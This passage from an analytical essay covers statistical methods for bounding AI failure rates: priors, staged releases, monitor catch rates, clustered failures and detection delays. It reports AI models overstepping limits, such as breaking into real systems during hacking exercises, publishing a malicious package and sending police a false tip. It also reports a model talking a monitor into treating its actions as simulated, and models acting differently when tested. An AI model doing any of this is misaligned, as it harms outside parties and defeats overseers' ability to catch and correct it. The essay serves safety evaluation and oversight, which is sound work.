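The same record could justify the starting confidence that conservative Bayesian inference requires. In 19 of the 20 cases, the real rate was at most four times the forecast. Extending Littlewood and Strigini's rule for past successes to allow for the one exception gives 91% confidence that the next real rate will also be within that limit. With a forecast of 1 failure per 100,000 replies, the company would then need about 10,700 failure-free replies in real use, instead of 30,000 without a prior, to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below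 10 per 100,000.

But at 100 million tasks a day, users would supply 30,000 replies in 26 seconds, so the prior hardly matters after release for failures this common. It is mainly useful before release, when a company can still fix the model or decide not to release it.

A company most needs a prior for failures so serious that it can't wait for users to run into them, such as an agent sabotaging the systems it works on. The case against borrowing is strong for these failures. The record of forecasts contains none of them, and the factor of 21 comes from behaviours that occur at least twice in 100,000 replies. They are also the failures that a capable model would have most reason to avoid in a test. An assessor who applied the factor to them would be assuming that a simulator's accuracy on chatbots' everyday lapses carries over to deliberate harm by agents, which nobody has tested.

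## What can a staged release add?

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a small group of users first and expands access only if nothing goes badly wrong. These users do real work with the model, so the results don't depend on how well a simulator imitates them, and the model is less likely to treat the conversations as a test. A staged release also collects data quickly. Three million independent conversations without a failure bound the failure rate at 1 in a million. A service with 100 million conversations a day would collect that many in 43 minutes, or in three days if it sent only 1% of its traffic to the new model. The full service would have 275 million conversations in under three days, whereas Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles.

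So a popular chatbot usually gets enough use to measure its failure rate, at least for failures that the company can tolerate while it counts them. It is harder to know whether any failures went undetected, and how much independent evidence a million conversations contain.

### Failures that nobody notices

If monitoring catches a fraction $s$ of failures, the number that the company records in $n$ conversations averages $spn$ instead of $pn$. The rule-of-three limit then rises from $3/n$ to

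$$\frac{3}{sn} .$$

With $s = 0.1$, 3 million conversations without a recorded failure only bound the rate at 1 in 100,000. The company needs 30 million to bring the bound back to 1 in a million.

It also needs to know $s$, which it can estimate by planting known failures in the logs. If the monitor catches all 59 of 59 planted failures, $s$ is at least 95% with 95% confidence. But this covers only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant, and real examples of serious failures are scarce.

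In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic then checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The safeguard that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of them. With so few cases, its true catch rate could be as low as 14% at 95% confidence, which would make the bound on the failure rate seven times as high as with perfect detection. Another safeguard would have stopped all three, but its true catch rate could still be as low as 37%.

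A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The catch rate may therefore be lowest for the most serious failures, and an average over all kinds of failure would hide this.

Monitors also miss incidents in transcripts they aren't run on. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts that the company believed could have involved internet access. The search left out another set that did involve internet access, so an incident from January went unnoticed until August. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe.

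### A false tip to the police

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some milder failures. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up sighting as a tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the test's rules forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

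Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts that the company had been reviewing old transcripts since July, but started with the hacking exercises and left "lower-risk" tests until last. The police couldn't have warned Anthropic because, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), their system had marked the tip as spam and they found it only after the company contacted them.

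The tip never reached a detective, and Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. But for 72 days, anyone counting false police tips would have counted none. If every failure in a staged release took that long to find, a 90-day stage with no known failures would be evidence only about its first 18 days, so the true bound would be five times the apparent one. A 30-day stage would provide no evidence, and a company that expanded its release every month would have expanded it twice before learning of the first failure.

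Reviewing the riskiest transcripts first is a sensible way to find the worst incidents. To bound the failure rate, the company should also review a random sample from every kind of use straight away. If careful reviewers find nothing in 30,000 randomly chosen conversations, the rate is below 1 in 10,000, however poor the automatic monitor is. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

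### A million conversations from 10,000 users

One person's conversations tend to be alike. Someone who does their accounts with a chatbot may run into the same flaw every week, while someone who asks it for recipes never does. Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. If each user has $m$ conversations and the correlation between failures in any two of them is $\rho$, then $n$ conversations are worth

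$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A million conversations from 10,000 users, with a correlation of 0.1, are worth about 92,000. A clean record then bounds the failure rate at 33 per million instead of 3.

The loss is this large because a user who has had one rare failure has about a 10% chance of another in each of their other 99 conversations. A typical failure therefore belongs to a cluster of about 11, and a clean record shows only that no cluster occurred. The 92,000 figure is the worst case, in which all clusters are the same size. If each user has their own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, the same clean record provides as much evidence as about 229,000 independent conversations.

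By the worst-case formula, 10,000 users can supply at most 100,000 independent conversations, however much they use the model. A million users with one conversation each would supply a million, if the users were independent of one another. A company that wants evidence should therefore admit more people in the early stages and limit how much each one uses the model.

The company can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because there are no failures to compare. It has to use more common failures and assume that the rare ones cluster in the same way. Rare failures may also cluster across users. In another case from Anthropic's October report, its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August, according to press reports cited by Novaknown. The dates suggest that many of the 20 had a common cause. If so, the number of independent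 failures is closer to two than to 20.

### When a clean record lowers confidence

Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* deals with an assessor who isn't sure whether failures cluster. It models use as a sequence of runs with two unknowns: the overall failure probability $X$, and the probability $\Lambda$ that a run fails if the one before it failed. With independent runs, $\Lambda$ equals $X$. The chance of $n$ clean runs is

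$$(1-X)\left(1-\frac{X(1-\Lambda)}{1-X}\right)^{n-1} .$$

If $\Lambda$ is 0.9, failures come in strings of ten on average. For software that fails once in 1,000 runs, this raises the chance of 3,000 clean runs from 5% to 74%.

Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless. But they find that an assessor needs a minimum level of confidence before testing starts. If the assessor starts with less, good results will eventually lower their confidence. In some cases, a clean record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures.

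A simplified case shows how this can happen. An assessor is 90% sure that a system fails once in a million runs, independently. There is a 9% chance that it fails once in 1,000 runs, also independently, and a 1% chance that it fails once in 1,000 but with perfect clustering, so that either all the runs in a trial fail or none do. As clean runs accumulate, the probability that the system is good changes as follows:

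| Clean runs | Probability that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 million | 97% |
| 5 million | 38% |

The first 10,000 runs rule out the ordinary bad system. After 5 million runs, the good system should have failed about five times, whereas the clustered system has a 99.9% chance of no failures, however many runs there are. Five isolated failures would have been better news than none, because they would have ruled out the clustered system.

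The last row assumes that a good system fails exactly once in a million runs, but an assessor would more likely conclude that it fails less often. The 1% doubt matters more in practice. No number of clean runs under the same conditions can remove it, so the company has to vary the conditions, with different users, tasks and weeks.

### How much can one safe period justify?

Before the first stage, most of the risk may come from a small chance that the system fails far more often than expected. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system with a 90% chance that its mishap rate is 1 in 10 million missions and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The probability of a mishap on the next mission is about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the higher rate is the true one. A thousand missions without a mishap would practically rule out that rate.

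*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this into a method for deciding how fast to expand. The method estimates how much further a system can operate with, say, a 95% chance of no mishap, rather than bounding its failure rate.

The assessor states only a prior probability $P$ that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have faults, let $x$ be the chance that it would have got through the past period without a mishap. For a future period $k$ times as long, the probability of no mishap is at least

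$$\min_{0\le x\le 1}\ \frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,x} .$$

With $P = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, the minimum is 94%. The least favourable system has about a 69% chance of surviving the past period but only a 16% chance of surviving the next one. A less reliable system would probably have failed already, and a more reliable one would probably survive the next period too.

| Future use, as a multiple of past use | Prior needed for a 95% chance of no mishap | Prior needed for 99% |
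|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |

The results at the top of the table still depend mostly on the prior. The method is more useful lower down, where an assessor who starts at 50% can justify 20% more use, then 20% more than the new total, and so on.

A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. With $k = 5$ and a constant number of cars, one safe year supports the next five. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, that safe year supports only about another year and a half. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company that has built cars at a steady rate for five years is covered for another 7.2 years, or 4.5 years if it then quadruples production.

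### Releasing a model in steps

The same method works for a chatbot. Say a company is 92% confident that its new model has no tendency towards a certain failure, which gives $k = 5$. After 100,000 clean conversations it can allow 500,000 more, then 3 million, and so on. The table shows what would happen if the company were wrong and the model failed once in 100,000 conversations:

| Stage | Conversations | Chance that the bad model gets this far unnoticed | Failures if it does |
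|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 100,000 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 37% | 5 |
| 3 | 3 million | 0.2% | 30 |
| 4 | 18 million | practically 0 | 180 |
| 5 | 108 million | practically 0 | 1,080 |

If the company reviews all the conversations at the end of each stage and stops when it finds a failure, it should expect about three failures in total. Releasing the model to everyone would cause 1,000 on the first day. The company estimates an 8% chance that the model is bad, and that chance is the same with or without stages. The stages mainly reduce the number of people a bad model harms before somebody withdraws it.

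Poor detection removes much of this benefit. If the monitor catches one failure in ten, the company can justify only 50,000 more conversations after 100,000 without a recorded failure, and it needs 18 further stages instead of four to reach the same total. If the company keeps the original steps anyway, a bad model will cause about 27 failures on average before the company notices one.

Clustering in the pilot can make the next stage relatively larger than the conversation counts suggest. The pilot of a million conversations from 10,000 users is equivalent to about 92,000 independent conversations. A second stage of 500,000 conversations, each with a new user, has half as many conversations but, in the worst case, 5.4 times as many independent chances of a failure, slightly more than $k = 5$ allows.

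For a language model, the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the model might have no faults. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to be very confident that a complex system based on machine learning is free of faults. They suggest instead using the probability that the failure rate is below some tiny value, but only while that rate would add little risk. With a goal of one failure per billion conversations, the approximation works for the first 10 million, which add about a 1% chance of a failure. By 100 million, a day's traffic for the full service, a model that only just met the goal would have almost a 10% chance of a failure.

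A single mishap also destroys all the confidence built up by this simple version of the method. Bishop and colleagues consider that reasonable in early operation, when a good system should have no mishaps, but say the method becomes inadequate later. A popular chatbot would reach that later stage within hours of its full release.

### What laboratories do and publish

Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about the model, lists results from the company's automated monitoring. The monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. It found no overtly malicious actions and no deliberate underperformance.

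At 100 million completions a day, these limits would allow 10,000 attempts to get around restrictions and 200 clear lies. The limits cover only what the monitor found, so if it caught only 14% of the lies, the true limit would be about 1,400 a day. The monitor found no malicious actions, but turning that result into a bound would require both the number of completions and the monitor's catch rate for malicious actions.

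OpenAI's replay study gives measured rates in real use. These are more informative than upper limits, but they depend on the accuracy of the study's automated grader.

Early users often have a different system from later users. The four hacking incidents took place in tests without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models. Such a test may overstate the danger of the released product. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners who run unreleased models without those safeguards. A pilot with carefully chosen companies could easily understate the danger, because those companies are less likely than the public to misuse the model.

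### What can change between stages

Each new stage relies on the failure rate staying the same. Bishop and colleagues say that frequent upgrades break this assumption unless the developer can show convincingly that the upgrades don't make the system less safe. Even a small doubt about that can require a lot of new exposure, as the two-version calculation for cars showed. A model that spends a month in each of five stages may be due for replacement just as it reaches everyone. With a detection delay of 72 days, the company might learn about a failure only after it has replaced the model.

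New uses have a similar effect. If developers connect the model to bank accounts after the pilot, and this soon makes up 5% of its use, the pilot can't rule out an overall failure rate of 5%. The company could give each new permission its own staged release and its own count.

Users who search for failures are a bigger problem, because they choose each message based on the result of the last one. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, if each attempt to extract dangerous instructions has a 1 in a million chance of success, someone who automates 3 million attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They can post the successful prompt online, and the failure rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100%. The relevant measure for these attacks is how much effort a success takes, and a month without failures among ordinary users is almost no evidence about that.

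### Which failures can early use bound?

Early use works best for failures that are common, easy to detect and tolerable in small numbers. At the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, a million replies would contain about 2,070 lies about tool results. If the lies were independent, that would be enough to measure the rate to within about 4%. The company can make this measurement in a day with 1% of its traffic, then decide whether the model is good enough for the other 99%.

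For rarer failures, the company can still get a useful bound if it accounts for clustering, missed failures and detection delay. Suppose a 30-day stage has 3 million conversations, ten from each of 300,000 users, with a correlation of 0.1 between conversations from the same user. The monitor catches half the failures and takes a week to do so. Clustering divides the effective sample by 1.9, imperfect detection halves it again, and the delay excludes the last seven days. If the company records no failures, the bound is about 5 per million, compared with 1 per million without these deductions. This is slightly pessimistic, because the monitor has several chances to detect a cluster of failures, but it is good enough for a claim about failures such as insulting replies.

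A staged release is no use for a harm so severe that one case is too many, such as an agent wiping a hospital's records. The large number of users is no longer an advantage, because it also multiplies the harm. Suppose the company wants to claim that such an event happens less than once a year across the whole service. At 100 million conversations a day, that means a failure rate below 1 in 36.5 billion, and the rule of three requires 110 billion conversations without a failure, or three years of full operation. After 30 days without a failure at full scale, the rate could still be 36 events a year, and the same 30 days at a smaller first stage would leave an even higher rate possible.

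If the company can block harmful actions before they run, it can count attempts instead of completed harms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a testing environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A similar system for customers' agents could let the company learn from blocked attempts without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

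But any attempt that such a classifier misses both causes harm and stays out of the count. If it catches a fraction $s$ of attempts and records none in $n$ conversations, the bound on the rate of completed harms is

$$\frac{3\,(1-s)}{s\,n} .$$

After 3 million conversations, the estimated rate of missed attempts is about 1 in 9 million conversations if the classifier catches 90% of attempts. It is about 1 in 600,000 if the classifier catches 37%, the lower limit for a safeguard that has stopped three incidents out of three. Even at 1 in 9 million, the classifier would miss 11 attempts a day at full scale.
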